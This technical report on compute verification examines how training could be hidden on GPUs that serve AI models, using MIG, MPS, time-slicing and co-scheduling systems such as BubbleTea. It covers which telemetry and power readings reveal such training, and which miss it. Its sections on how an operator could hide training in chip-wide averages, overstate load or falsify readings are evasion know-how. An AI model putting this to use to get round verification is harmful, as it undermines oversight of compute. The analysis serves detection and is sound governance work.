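Large training runs use many chips, which have to combine their results at every step. In the simplest arrangement, each chip holds a full copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch, and then the chips average their gradients. On NVIDIA GPUs, programs usually do this with NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs.

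MIG limits such exchanges. NVIDIA lists NCCL as unsupported with MIG. With driver version 570, a GPU instance can copy data directly to another instance on the same GPU, but not to an instance on another GPU or to an undivided GPU. It can use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads and writes GPU memory without passing the data through the host's processor. These limits seem to have persisted. The AWS guide covers servers that need driver 595 and still rules out both NCCL and direct transfers between GPUs under MIG. NVIDIA's *NCCL Release 2.31.2* fixes a problem with several workers on one GPU but announces no support for MIG.

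At least part of the problem with NCCL is in its software. *Flex-MIG* (2025) traces it to how the library identifies GPUs. Every GPU has an address on the PCIe bus, which connects it to the host computer, and all the instances on one GPU share that address. When two instances of the same GPU join a job, NCCL treats them as one device listed twice and aborts. *Flex-MIG* argues that NCCL needs a way to tell instances apart, and that instances on the same host should then exchange data through the host's memory.

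The missing support would limit a cloud tenant who uses standard tools, but a state or a large company could modify the library or write its own. A verifier therefore shouldn't treat MIG as a barrier to large runs in a treaty setting.

Such a run would still lose some speed. According to an answer in the NVIDIA forum thread *A100 MIG inter-instance communication*, distributed training over RDMA is possible but much less efficient than using a larger instance or turning MIG off, because all the traffic has to leave the GPU and cross the network.

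The loss can be estimated. Suppose each instance has a full copy of a model with P parameters, processes T tokens per step, performs F operations per second and sends R bytes per second over the network. In a common method of averaging, each worker sends about twice the size of the gradients, which is 4P bytes. Then:

- time to exchange gradients ≈ 4P / R
- time to compute them ≈ 6PT / F
- exchange time as a share of compute time ≈ 2F / 3RT

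The size of the model cancels out, so the loss depends on how many tokens each instance processes between exchanges. An H100 instance with three compute slices has 60 of the chip's 132 SMs, according to a talk at FOSDEM, an open-source software conference. At half its peak speed, such an instance performs about 225 trillion operations per second. Over a 400-gigabit network link, which carries 50 GB per second, the exchange adds about 18% to the time with 16,384 tokens per step and about 73% with 4,096, either of which a patient operator could accept. Both figures assume that nothing else uses the link and that computing stops during the exchange.

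The gradient traffic may be more useful to the verifier than the slowdown. With a 2.5-billion-parameter model and 16,384 tokens per step, each instance would send 10 GB of gradients about every 1.3 seconds. All of it would pass through a network card, where the verifier may be able to measure it. Chatbot replies are text and use very little of such a link, but a service that spreads one model over several machines also has heavy traffic.

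NVIDIA ran a single physics simulation across two instances of one Blackwell GPU, with each half needing only about 3% of its data from the other. With the GPU capped at 400 watts, the split version ran up to 2.25 times as fast as the unsplit one, because moving less data between the chip's two dies saved power. At higher power limits, the delay from passing messages made some of the split runs slightly slower. NVIDIA doesn't recommend the method in general, but the experiment shows that a job can run well across instances when they exchange little data.

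#### MPS and time-slicing

Other ways of sharing a chip don't cut these links. BubbleTea's training processes ran under MPS on four A100s and wrote results directly into each other's GPU memory over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. The memory-locality partitions of Blackwell chips also run under MPS and keep the whole GPU's direct links. In an NVIDIA test, data moved at about 2,400 GB per second between two partitions of the same B200. Between partitions on different B200s, it moved at about 750 GB per second, about fifteen times the speed of the network link in the example above.

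With time-slicing, each process has an ordinary GPU to itself during its turn, so the obstacle to training is timing rather than the links. Workers can average their gradients only when all of them have results ready, and a GPU busy with serving keeps the others waiting. If eight chips each gave training half of their time in independent turns, all eight would be training at once only 1/256 of the time. A job that rarely exchanged gradients would lose less time, because each worker could compute through many turns before it had to wait.

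For a verifier who wants to limit large hidden runs, a MIG layout is therefore more useful than an MPS cap of the same size. MIG forces traffic between chips onto the network, while an MPS cap limits the SMs each job can use but still lets the job use NVLink.

### How schedulers use the spare compute

The compute that serving leaves idle limits how fast training can go. Researchers have built many schedulers to use this idle compute, and an honest operator may well run one for efficiency. The verifier can use the schedulers' test results to estimate how much training fits beside a service and how much users would notice.

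Many of these schedulers use a small library in front of CUDA that intercepts each request to run a kernel and holds it until the scheduler releases it. The scheduler can give serving priority by releasing serving kernels first. It generally can't stop a kernel that has started, so it has to keep the training kernels short or stop releasing them a little before serving needs the chip. Some schedulers also reserve a group of SMs for serving.

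A verifier on the host can look for such a library. Two of the systems below use a standard Linux feature that loads a chosen library ahead of all others, and the machine's settings list the libraries loaded this way. If the verifier finds one, something is controlling the kernels, and the verifier has reason to ask the operator what it is for. A program can also have a scheduler built in, so the absence of a library is only weak evidence that nothing controls the kernels.

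Orion, a scheduler from 2024, is an early example. *SpecInF* (Lv, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes it as combining small training and inference jobs at the thread level, and considers this approach unsuitable for cloud containers. Later papers compare their systems with Orion.

#### Serving in the gaps of training

In SpecInF, training is the main job and inference fills its gaps, the reverse of a hidden trainer on a serving chip. When several GPUs train one model together, each often has to wait for data from the others. In one test by Lv and colleagues, four GPUs spent nearly 30% of their time waiting. Across several training jobs, average use of compute ranged from 20% to 80%, and 10–20% of the memory was free.

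The system counts the kernels the training job launches in each interval of about 2 milliseconds. Consecutive intervals with no launches suggest that training is waiting for data. The scheduler then releases inference kernels, slowly at first and faster if the gap continues, and stops when training resumes. It takes live requests from the queue one at a time, and only when the expected gap is long enough to answer the request.

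On four A100s with 40 GB each, inference without deadlines ran at 23–84% of its speed on a dedicated GPU. Training lost less than 7% of its speed with up to four inference programs on each GPU, compared with up to 61% when the same mix ran without a scheduler. For live requests, SpecInF cut the 95th-percentile latency (the delay that only the slowest 5% of requests exceed) by up to 67% compared with MPS, but latency was still higher than on a dedicated GPU. The inference models, which included GPT2-large and the image classifier ResNet152, were small by current standards.

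A working service therefore gives a verifier no evidence that serving is the chip's main job. An operator could declare the inference but not the training, and users would still get responses. If the service is light enough, hidden training could use nearly all of the chip's capacity.

#### Reserving SMs for serving

*Determinism-Preserving GPU Spatial Sharing with VITAMIN-E* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses SMs for each kernel separately. VITAMIN-E uses green contexts, which tie work to specific SMs. Creating a green context takes time, so the system prepares a pool of them in various sizes at the start. On a GPU with 132 SMs, for example, a context with 8 SMs is paired with one that has the other 124. When a kernel is ready, the scheduler sends it unchanged to a free context. The scheduler can also reserve one context permanently for serving. If an upcoming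 inference kernel will need more SMs, the scheduler stops sending training work to those SMs in advance and lets the kernels already running there finish.

Yang and colleagues paired the training of two small models, ResNet and BERT, with inference on the language models Llama 3 and GPT-J, on a single H20 GPU. They compared VITAMIN-E with time-sharing, MPS, MIG, Orion and their own reproduction of LithOS, a scheduler that splits kernels into smaller pieces. Averaged over the four pairs, VITAMIN-E trained 1.05 to 1.36 times as fast as the other systems, and its 99th-percentile inference latency was 8–58% lower. LithOS came closest on latency, though the reproduction may lack some of the original's optimizations. These figures only compare ways of sharing the GPU, so they can't be used to estimate what share of the chip is available for training, but they show that an operator with a good scheduler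 can get up to about a third more training from the same spare capacity, with less delay for users.

The gains were small when the chip had little idle time for the scheduler to fill. When two ordinary training jobs shared one GPU and kept it nearly full, VITAMIN-E beat the best alternative by only 8–11%. Its lead reached 84% when the jobs often had to wait because they offloaded data to the host or worked across several GPUs.

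A verifier would notice such a system more easily by its memory use than by the delay it adds. In a test with one matrix multiplication, the 95th-percentile time rose only from 404 to 407 microseconds, while the pool of contexts took up to about 1.2 GB of GPU memory.

The second concerns the model's answers, which can change when a scheduler splits a kernel differently, because the chip then adds numbers in a different order and rounds differently. In a test that imitated this kind of splitting, the language model chose a different next token in 5 of 100 repetitions. With VITAMIN-E, the results were identical to the last bit in every run. A verifier who reruns the declared model and compares its answers therefore can't count on finding traces of a second job.

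#### Training in the gaps of serving

BubbleTea comes closest to the case that worries a verifier, because it fine-tunes a language model on the same GPUs that serve it. It is designed for mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Operators often spread the experts across GPUs. The router sends more tokens to some GPUs than to others, so the GPUs with fewer tokens finish early and wait. Balmau and colleagues call this wait a bubble.

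Bubbles occur mainly in prefill. With 8,000-token prompts and two GPUs, the typical bubble lasted 0.29 milliseconds per layer, about 14% of the experts' compute time. In decode, it lasted only 5 to 25 microseconds, too short to use. Operators already try to balance the load between GPUs, but bubbles still took up 8–13% of prefill time after balancing.

BubbleTea fills them in four steps:

1. Before serving begins, a compiler derives the backward pass from the served model and cuts it into pieces that take at most 50 microseconds.
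2. In each layer, once the router has assigned the tokens, the system predicts how long each GPU will wait. It counts the blocks of tokens on the busiest GPU, subtracts the blocks on the GPU in question, and multiplies the difference by the time per block. The typical error is about 9 microseconds.
3. When a GPU finishes its own experts, it starts on the waiting pieces of training.
4. It stops starting new pieces 60 microseconds before the predicted end of the bubble, so that none of them delays serving.

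The system also trains during decode and whenever no requests are waiting, as earlier schedulers do.

Balmau and colleagues measured the trade-off between training speed and serving delay on four A100s, which served the 30-billion-parameter model Qwen3-30B-A3B under a heavy load of 4,000-token prompts. When training ran only during decode and idle time, it processed 0.73 examples per second. The table shows the results when training also ran during prefill, with 90th-percentile delays relative to serving alone.

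| Rule for training during prefill | Training examples per second | Delay before the first token | Delay between tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Any GPU may train until the layer's results are combined | 2.11 | 5.03× | 1.19× |
| The same, with safeguards for serving | 1.33 | 1.03× | 1.13× |
| Safeguards and a predicted bubble for each GPU | 1.00 | 1.01× | 1.04× |

An operator who cares about the users can run only half of the possible training, because running all of it would make users wait five times as long for a reply to begin.

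BubbleTea kept both delays within 10% of serving alone in 50 of the 63 combinations of model, load and prompt length. An older scheduler, LLMStation, did so in 44 and trained more slowly in every setting. A standard trainer run beside the server under MPS, capped at 40% of the SMs, did so in 22. When the server was busy, this trainer made the wait for the first token 6 to 12 times as long. In a replay of traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud, BubbleTea trained 14 times as fast as the standard trainer and raised the 90th-percentile wait for the first token by no more than 3%, compared with 18% for the standard trainer.

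A verifier could measure a service's delays by sending it test requests. Delays far above normal for the declared load would be a reason to look closer, and this test would probably detect a standard training job on a busy chip. Normal delays don't rule out training, because a rise of a few percent is easy to mistake for ordinary variation and the verifier seldom has a clean measurement of the same server without training.

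FlexLLM, another scheduler, adds fine-tuning to a round of serving when its planner finds spare capacity in that round. Balmau and colleagues argue that it would find almost none with long prompts, because prefill already fills the busiest GPU and the planner sets one budget for all the GPUs. They didn't test FlexLLM, and it may fit in more fine-tuning when prompts are short or the load is light.

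#### How much training these results amount to

Multiplying examples per second by operations per example gives the training compute. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 3 billion parameters for each token. If a training example has 500 tokens, a high estimate for the short instructions in this dataset, LoRA needs about 4 × 3 billion × 500 = 6 trillion operations per example. One example per second would therefore use about 0.5% of the four A100s' combined peak. In the tests of this model with steady traffic, the standard trainer never exceeded 0.43 examples per second, and BubbleTea was at most 12.4 times as fast, so its best result in those tests was probably below 3% of the peak.

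These rates are low for chips whose tensor cores are idle most of the time during decode, because the pieces of training were short, the system processed only one or two examples at once, and serving always came first. An operator who trains with large batches on a server with little traffic should get much more training out of the same chip. The verifier can take the measured rates as what a busy, well-run service has room for, but not as an upper limit.

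### Set a ceiling for the chip

The verifier can combine these limits by taking the arithmetic capacity that serving leaves unused, assuming that training uses half of it, and comparing the result with the threshold in an agreement. The table does this for the draft treaty's lower threshold of 10^22 operations. The first two rows are upper limits for an 80 GB H100. In the second, serving the 32 users from the memory example takes a tenth of the tensor cores' time. The last row is BubbleTea's measured rate per A100 on a busy server.

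| Arrangement | Largest model in full training | Trillion operations per second | Time to reach 10^22 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MIG instance with 60 SMs and 40 GB | 2.5 billion | 225 | 17 months |
| MPS or time-slicing, lightly loaded server | 1.9 billion | 445 | 9 months |
| BubbleTea, busy server | LoRA only | 1.5 | over 200 years |

The undivided chip leaves less memory for training than the MIG instance does, but almost twice the compute. The MIG instance would worry the verifier more if the agreement limits the size of models, and the undivided chip would if it limits the amount of training. Neither H100 could reach the threshold quickly alone, but a thousand lightly loaded ones could reach it in about six hours of computing if the links between them were fast enough.

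The ceiling also depends heavily on the serving load. If serving took up nine tenths of the same H100's tensor-core time, the second row would fall from 445 to about 50 trillion operations per second. An operator hiding training therefore has a reason to overstate the load, so the verifier needs evidence of it from a source other than the operator's log.

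## Read the chip's own counters, and know what they cover

An NVIDIA GPU continuously measures its own activity, and a verifier can compare these measurements, called telemetry, with the declared load. The two main interfaces for reading them are NVML and DCGM. NVML gives basic readings such as power and memory use. DCGM, NVIDIA's monitoring software for data centers, adds readings from hardware counters, which are small circuits that count events such as busy cycles.

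### What each reading measures

Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine NVML readings once a second: GPU utilization, memory utilization, memory used, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and PCIe traffic in each direction. Every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation offers them, and collecting them doesn't measurably slow the chip. The table combines these with the main DCGM readings, which NVIDIA defines in *Profiling* and *Field Identifiers*. A warp is a group of 32 threads that an SM runs together.

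| Reading | Interface | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| GPU utilization | NVML | Share of time with at least one kernel running |
| Memory utilization | NVML | Share of time with reads or writes to the GPU's memory |
| Memory used | Both | Amount of GPU memory in use |
| Power | Both | Watts for the entire board |
| Total energy | Both | Energy consumption since the driver last loaded |
| Temperature and clock speeds | Both | Current values for the chip and its memory |
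| PCIe traffic | Both | Data rate to and from the host |
| Engine activity | DCGM | Share of time with any part of the compute or graphics engines busy |
| SM activity | DCGM | Share of time with at least one warp on an SM, averaged over all SMs |
| Tensor activity | DCGM | Share of cycles with the tensor cores active |
| Memory activity | DCGM | Share of cycles with data moving to or from the GPU's memory |
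| NVLink traffic | DCGM | Data rate to and from other GPUs |

Memory utilization and memory used are easy to confuse. A chip that holds a large model but receives no requests has a high value for memory used and almost no memory utilization. Memory activity is also easy to misread, because real programs can reach only about 80%.

DCGM has many other fields, including the reasons the chip has lowered its clock. A GPU may not support every field, so the verifier should first query DCGM for the ones that chip supports.

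### Why a "100% utilized" GPU may be nearly idle

NVML's GPU utilization is the percentage of time in which at least one kernel was running, however small. If a single kernel runs continuously on one of an H100's 132 SMs, GPU utilization is 100%, while SM activity is 1/132, or about 0.8%.

SM activity can also overstate how much computation the chip is doing, because it counts warps that are waiting for data from memory. Tensor activity reflects the amount of arithmetic more closely. The Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference* uses SM activity as its primary sign of real compute use and calls tensor activity critical for AI workloads.

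These readings can differ widely. In the earlier example of an H100 serving an 8-billion-weight model to 32 users, GPU utilization would be close to 100% during continuous decoding, and memory activity would be close to its practical maximum. Tensor activity would be only about 11%, because each 4.7-millisecond round needs only about 0.5 milliseconds of arithmetic.

Now suppose the operator gives half the chip's time to a training job that keeps the tensor cores half busy. Tensor activity rises to about 30%, but GPU utilization stays near 100%, so a verifier who looked only at utilization would see no change.

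High tensor activity isn't proof of training, since prefill also keeps the tensor cores busy. The verifier can estimate how much tensor activity the declared serving should cause:

expected tensor activity ≈ 2P × tokens per second / F

Here P is the number of weights in the served model, F is the chip's peak operations per second, and the token count includes both prompts and replies. With half of the chip's time, the service produces about 3,400 tokens per second, which accounts for about 5.5% tensor activity and leaves the other 25% to be explained.

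Part of such a gap may be harmless. For example, a kernel can pad a small batch to fit the tensor cores' fixed block sizes, which keeps the cores active without adding useful work. The conversion from activity to operations is also approximate. In a load test by NVIDIA, an A100 with about 93% tensor activity performed about 253 trillion operations per second, below the 290 trillion that is 93% of its peak. A clock below its maximum would explain the difference, so the verifier should also record clock speed. Overstating the serving load would hide part of the gap.

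When tensor activity is low, SM activity helps narrow down the cause. If both are 20%, a few SMs may be working hard, or all of them may be working hard for a fifth of the time. If SM activity is 100% and tensor activity is 20%, all the SMs have work but spend most of their time on something other than matrix multiplication, such as waiting for memory.

### Which jobs a reading covers

In every sharing mode, power readings are available only for the whole board, so estimating one partition's power takes a separate calculation. The scope of the activity and memory readings depends on the mode.

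Under MIG, NVML's ordinary utilization reading isn't available. An answer in the NVIDIA forum thread *Method of calculating GPU utilization when applying NVIDIA Multi-Instance GPU* recommends DCGM, which can report activity for each GPU instance and each compute instance inside it. The instance list in nvidia-smi shows how much memory each instance is using. NVIDIA doesn't support profiling of resources that instances share, so a verifier shouldn't expect separate figures for PCIe traffic.

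With time-slicing, DCGM's activity readings cover all the jobs together. NVML can report each process's GPU memory and SM utilization, and the open-source monitoring tool nvitop prints both. For virtual GPUs, NVIDIA's *vGPU Utilization and Accounting* describes a similar function, which lists every process that used the physical GPU during the last sample period. If a serving process shows 40% SM utilization and an unexplained process shows 55%, the verifier knows that a second job takes more than half of the chip's time, but not what kind of work it is.

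Per-process figures are less useful under MPS. If the GPU process list shows only the MPS server, the clients' figures may be missing. If SM utilization measures time in use, as the chip-wide figure does, two clients running together could both show high values even though one used most of the SMs.

| Reading | MIG | MPS | Time-slicing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, energy, temperature, clocks | Whole chip | Whole chip | Whole chip |
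| PCIe and NVLink traffic | Whole chip | Whole chip | Whole chip |
| Memory used | Each instance | Whole chip; each client if listed | Whole chip and each process |
| NVML utilization | Not available | Whole chip; unreliable for each client | Whole chip and each process |
| DCGM engine, SM and tensor activity | Whole chip and each instance | Whole chip | Whole chip |

If one process serves a model and trains another, as green contexts or CUDA streams allow, none of these readings separates the two jobs. A profiler can examine individual kernels, but it may slow the chip too much for continuous use. Rahman and Tajdari cite a monitoring system called WAVE, whose profiler increased running time by 1,200–5,300%. A verifier could reserve profilers for short inspections.

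### How a chip average can mislead

Even under MIG, an operator might supply readings only for the whole chip. These are averages over all the usable SMs, including any that don't belong to an instance.

An example from NVIDIA shows the effect. An administrator divides a 40 GB A100 into two 3g.20gb instances with 42 SMs each. The chip has 98 SMs available in MIG mode, so the instances hold 84 of the 98, or 85.7%. With a test program running in both, DCGM reports about 98.6% engine activity for each instance but only 84.5% for the chip:

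0.857 × 0.986 = 0.845

Both instances are nearly full, and the other 14 SMs can't do any work until the administrator assigns them to an instance. A verifier who saw only the chip-wide 84.5% might wrongly think that the two jobs could do almost a fifth more work. Tensor activity is also higher within the instances, at about 95.2% in each compared with 81.6% for the chip.

A chip average can also hide one busy instance behind a quiet one. Suppose the same A100 has a 4g.20gb instance with 56 SMs for serving and a 3g.20gb instance with 42 SMs for hidden training. Tensor activity is 5% in the serving instance and 70% in the training instance. The average for the chip is:

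(56 × 0.05 + 42 × 0.70) / 98 = 0.33

Tensor activity of 33% could easily come from a service that processes long prompts. Separate readings for each instance would show that almost all the activity is in the instance that isn't serving.

If the operator supplies readings for the chip and the serving instance but leaves out the third, the verifier can calculate it:

(98 × 0.33 − 56 × 0.05) / 42 ≈ 0.70

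This calculation works only if the verifier knows the layout and nobody has falsified the readings. Under MPS or time-slicing, the verifier can't do it because DCGM doesn't report activity for individual processes.

Averages over time can hide training in the same way. If tensor activity is 70% for twelve minutes and 5% for the rest of the hour, the hourly average is 18%. The verifier should therefore ask for the individual samples.

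### How often the readings update

DCGM samples its activity readings once a second by default and can sample as often as every 100 milliseconds. NVML's utilization reading covers between a sixth of a second and one second, depending on the GPU.

Both are slow compared with the switching between jobs. A time-slicing turn lasts at most 30 milliseconds, and each piece of training in BubbleTea lasts at most 50 microseconds. Even the shortest DCGM sample therefore mixes several turns of serving and training. The training still raises the average, but the verifier can't see the jobs alternate. A training step that lasts a second or more may produce a visible rise and fall.

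Faster sampling can also return zeros for work that took place, because DCGM has to switch between readings that some GPUs can't collect at the same time. It estimates each one from part of the interval. A V100, for example, can't collect SM activity and tensor activity together, while a T4 can. The command "dcgmi profile --list" shows which readings a GPU can collect together, and the verifier should choose a set that doesn't need switching.

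Developer tools, like MIG setup, can cause innocent gaps in the record. Tools such as Nsight Systems need the same counters as DCGM, so NVIDIA tells users to pause DCGM's collection while the tools run. During a pause, the readings are blank for every GPU that the same DCGM service monitors. An agreement could require operators to announce pauses in advance. Reading these counters requires administrator rights, which an outside verifier won't have unless the operator grants them.

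Running totals help with the timing problem because the difference between two readings includes the work done between them, as long as nothing has reset the counter or interrupted collection. NVIDIA lists DCGM fields that keep running totals of SM cycles and tensor-core cycles. The energy total works the same way but resets when the driver reloads, so the verifier needs a record of reloads.

### What the power sensor misses

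DCGM's activity readings average over the whole interval when no switching is needed, but the power sensor on some GPUs measures only part of the interval. Yang, Adámek and Armour (*Part-time Power Measurements*, 2023) tested over 70 NVIDIA GPUs with a program that alternates between high and low power at a known rate. For some of the GPUs, they compared the readings with those from an external meter between the power supply and the GPU.

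| GPU and reading | New value every | Period averaged |
|---|---:|---:|
| V100 | 20 ms | 10 ms |
| A100 | 100 ms | 25 ms |
| H100, "instant" reading | 100 ms | 25 ms |
| H100, default reading | 100 ms | 1 s |

An A100's power reading therefore covers only a quarter of each interval. In one test, the reported power ranged from 80 to 200 watts across four consecutive runs of the same kernel. The H100's default reading avoids such jumps by averaging over one second, but this also smooths out short phases of training, such as an optimizer update.

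The gap can cause large errors in energy estimates. For a load that repeated every 100 milliseconds on an A100, the error in measured energy had a standard deviation of up to 30%. Adding a few delays of 25 milliseconds to the program reduced this to under 5%, because the sensor then sampled different parts of the load. A verifier can't add delays to an operator's work, but the timing of real requests varies, so a long recording of a service should sample different parts of the load anyway.

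These tests cover GPUs only up to the H100's generation, so they don't show whether a B200 has the same gap. But the slow updates have persisted. *PowerSensor3* (2025) reports that even instantaneous readings on NVIDIA GPUs refresh only about ten times a second. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) describes NVML's power reading as a one-second average, which is too slow for short periods of decoding, and therefore relies mainly on the energy total. That total may depend on the same sensor, so a verifier shouldn't assume it has no gaps.

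A verifier can work out how long a newer chip's power sensor averages its readings without using an external meter. The verifier runs a program that switches between high and low power at a known rate, calculates what the sensor would report if it averaged over 10, 25 or 100 milliseconds, and finds the length that best matches the actual readings. Yang, Adámek and Armour got almost the same results this way as with a meter.

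They also found that the readings can be wrong by about 5%, although NVIDIA's documentation gives an error of 5 watts. For an H100 drawing 700 watts, 5% is 35 watts, which could be enough to hide a small training job. But each GPU's error is a nearly constant proportion of its power draw, so the verifier can detect smaller changes by comparing a GPU's readings with its own earlier ones than with those of another GPU of the same model.

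### What confidential computing withholds

Some NVIDIA GPUs have a confidential-computing mode, which protects a customer's data and code from the owner of the machine. The customer's program runs in a protected virtual machine, and the GPU encrypts the data it exchanges with the host.

The mode also removes some of the verifier's best evidence. NVIDIA disables all performance counters when the mode is fully on, because an attacker could use them to infer what a program is doing. DCGM's activity readings come from hardware counters, so a verifier should expect to lose the readings for SM, tensor and memory activity. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the GPU also gives only basic information about the card's health to the machine's management controller, a small separate computer that technicians use for remote maintenance.

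NVIDIA doesn't list power, temperature or memory use among the disabled counters, so NVML may still provide them. But the driver, and therefore NVML, normally runs inside the customer's virtual machine. NVIDIA (2025) warns in its *Secure AI Operations Guide* against installing the driver on the host, so a cloud provider who could otherwise read the GPU directly may have to rely on software the customer controls.

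A development setting called CC-DevTools makes the performance counters available again but weakens the mode's security. It would suit a test run with the operator's cooperation better than everyday service that handles private data.

Confidential computing does limit how an operator could share the chip, because the same guide lists both MPS and MIG as unsupported. If the verifier can confirm that the mode is on, the main remaining possibilities are time-slicing between programs and running several jobs inside one program. DCGM has a field for the mode, but the operator's software could alter it, so the verifier needs stronger evidence.

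### Whether to trust the readings

A hostile operator's software can falsify any of these readings. A verifier can use NVIDIA's load generator to check whether the readings respond correctly, but altered software could report accurately during the test and misreport later.

For telemetry that a hostile operator can't falsify, Rahman and Tajdari list three requirements:

1. **A protected read path.** The monitoring program must get the values from a place that the operator's software can't alter, such as a protected area of the GPU's firmware.
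2. **Signed telemetry.** The chip must sign the readings with a key held in its hardware, so that nobody can change them on the way to the verifier. Each signed message should also include a fresh random number from the verifier, which rules out the replay of old readings.
3. **A verified monitor.** The verifier needs proof that the program that reads and analyzes the telemetry is the agreed version.

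Parts of this already exist. The GPUs that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe have an identity key built into the chip and run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. They can prove to a remote party which firmware they are running, a process called attestation. But attestation doesn't prove that a power reading is genuine if ordinary software handles the reading afterwards. In full confidential-computing mode, which relies on attestation, the most useful counters are off.

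NVIDIA has also begun to combine telemetry with attestation. The trade publication Converge Digest describes Fleet Intelligence, a service that collects readings from many GPUs through a program on each host. NVIDIA has published the program's code, so a verifier could check what it is supposed to collect. But the program runs on the host, so a hostile operator might feed it false values unless the chip signs the readings.

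The operator has the chip, so they could also attack it physically. NVIDIA's confidential-computing design is meant to protect against basic physical attacks, such as reading the data on a cable, but not sophisticated ones. O'Gara and colleagues argue that verification hardware will need strong protection against tampering, which states might attempt. They also warn that changes to chips take a long time to reach the market.

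Until such protections exist, a verifier who doesn't trust the operator should treat telemetry as part of the operator's declaration and test it against other evidence. For example, average power over an hour, multiplied by that hour, should match the increase in the energy total, although a careful operator could falsify both. An off-chip probe is a stronger check. If it measures much more power than the chip's telemetry shows, the telemetry is wrong or the two instruments cover different things. A GPU on a plug-in card can draw up to 75 watts through its slot, which a probe around the power cables misses, so the probe should normally show slightly less than the true total.

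## Divide the power reading between partitions

A GPU running two jobs gives the verifier only one power reading. If the verifier could divide that reading between the jobs, they could compare the serving job's share with the declared load and ask the operator to explain the rest. But any division is only an estimate, and the verifier has no true value for each job to check it against.

MIG is the best starting point because DCGM reports activity separately for each instance. IBM's *On the Partitioning of GPU Power among Multi-Instances* uses these readings to divide the power of an 80 GB A100 among its instances, with the aim of billing cloud customers fairly for energy and carbon. A verifier can use the same method but has to treat its errors differently.

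### Estimate each instance's share

The method handles idle power and active power separately. An 80 GB A100 draws about 85 watts when idle at high clock speeds, and 400 to 450 watts at its peak. Idle power doesn't depend on what the jobs do, so the method divides it among instances in proportion to their size. An instance with *k* compute slices gets *k*/*n* of it, where *n* is the total number of compute slices in instances with jobs.

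Active power takes four steps:

1. Run a range of known workloads on a whole GPU, and fit a model that predicts power from DCGM's activity readings.
2. Convert each instance's readings to the scale of the whole chip. For example, 70% tensor activity in an instance with three of the seven slices becomes 30%.
3. Put the converted readings into the model, which predicts the chip's power if that instance's job were running alone. Subtract the idle power to get a raw estimate, *A*, for the instance.
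4. Rescale the raw estimates so that they add up to the measured active power.

The result for each instance is:

instance power = (*k* / *n*) × idle power + (*A* / sum of all *A*) × (total power − idle power)

Suppose the chip draws 300 watts, of which 85 are idle power, leaving 215 watts of active power. It has one instance with two slices and one with three, and the model's raw estimates for them are 100 and 200 watts. These estimates add up to 300 watts, so the verifier multiplies each by 215/300 to make their sum match the measured active power.

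| Watts | Two-slice instance | Three-slice instance | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Idle power | 34 | 51 | 85 |
| Raw active estimate | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Rescaled active power | 72 | 143 | 215 |
| Idle plus rescaled active power | 106 | 194 | 300 |

If the job in the two-slice instance stopped, the other instance's idle share would rise from 51 to 85 watts, even though its own job hadn't changed. A verifier who tracks an instance's power over time should therefore compare only the active part.

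### Why the estimates go wrong

In one test, the IBM researchers served a 3-billion-parameter Granite model on a two-slice instance and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on a three-slice instance. The summed power estimates were well above the measured total, with an average error of about 40%. The power models were inaccurate at low activity, so even when both instances were idle, the prediction was about 70 watts too high, which is more than a small hidden job might draw.

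One difficulty is that the power of two jobs doesn't add up. The IBM researchers ran arithmetic on 32-bit and 64-bit numbers (FP32 and FP64), which use different cores in each SM, and kept all the data on the chip so that memory traffic wouldn't affect the result. Power rose in a straight line with activity when each type of work ran alone, but the chip drew much less than the two lines predicted when both ran together. The gap was smaller when both jobs used the same type of core. Training and serving both rely mainly on tensor cores, so their power may add up better, but the experiment didn't include that pair.

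The same level of activity can also take different amounts of power. The researchers compared ten programs that multiply matrices in different ways, and power rose most steeply with activity in the least optimized ones. Models fitted to one kind of work failed on another. For example, a simple linear model fitted to Llama serving often had an error above 90% on matrix multiplication. A model fitted to a mixture of workloads did best. A verifier should therefore include training runs in the mixture, since a model fitted only to the declared serving could badly misjudge hidden training.

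The readings used in the calculation add their own errors. A user in the NVIDIA forum thread *MIG Instances Utilization Calculation* found that the weighted activity of instances of different sizes didn't add up to DCGM's figure for the whole chip. The figures do match in NVIDIA's documented example, which has two equal instances. A verifier should test the weighted sum on the actual layout before relying on it.

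The total power reading can also be wrong, especially over short periods. *Magneton* (2025) reports that GPUs' built-in power readings can lag by hundreds of milliseconds and differ from a physical meter's by up to 80%. To correct for this, it replays a short operation until the reading settles. A cooperative operator could let the verifier use this method to calibrate a power model on the declared work.

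#### Fit the model while the jobs run

The IBM researchers got steadier results from a model fitted to the jobs actually running on the chip. The model takes each instance's activity readings as separate inputs and learns to predict the measured total power. To estimate one instance's power, they set the other instances' activity to zero, subtracted the idle power and rescaled as before.

They tested this with three language models on instances of one, two and three slices, starting and stopping some of the jobs during the test. If the division is sound, a job with a steady load should keep the same active power when other jobs start or stop. With the earlier kind of power model, the two-slice job's power appeared to rise when the three-slice job started, but with the new kind it hardly changed. None of the four types of power model they tried took more than two seconds to fit on about 7,400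 samples.

The method also needs the jobs to vary, because it learns each instance's power from changes in activity. If hidden training runs at a constant level for the whole recording, the model can't separate its power from the idle power, and the estimate can be steady but wrong. To avoid this, the verifier can measure the empty chip's idle power beforehand or ask the operator to pause each instance in turn.

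### Keep the gap that rescaling removes

Rescaling suits billing because it makes the shares always add up to the total. For a verifier, a mismatch between the estimates and the total may be the most useful result, and rescaling removes it.

If the same chip draws 300 watts but the activity readings give raw estimates of only 50 and 65 watts, those estimates and the idle power together account for 200 watts, leaving 100 watts unexplained. Rescaling multiplies both estimates by 215/115 and gives final shares of about 127 and 173 watts. These add up to 300, so the unexplained power now looks like ordinary consumption by the declared jobs.

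The verifier should therefore calculate the residual before rescaling:

residual = total power − idle power − sum of all *A*

Here the residual is 100 watts. In the earlier example, it was 300 − 85 − 300 = −85 watts, which shows that the model alone can produce a residual far from zero. To learn what is normal, the verifier can record the residual while the chip runs known jobs at various loads. If −85 watts is normal for a certain load, a residual of −20 watts leaves about 65 watts unexplained, even though it is negative.

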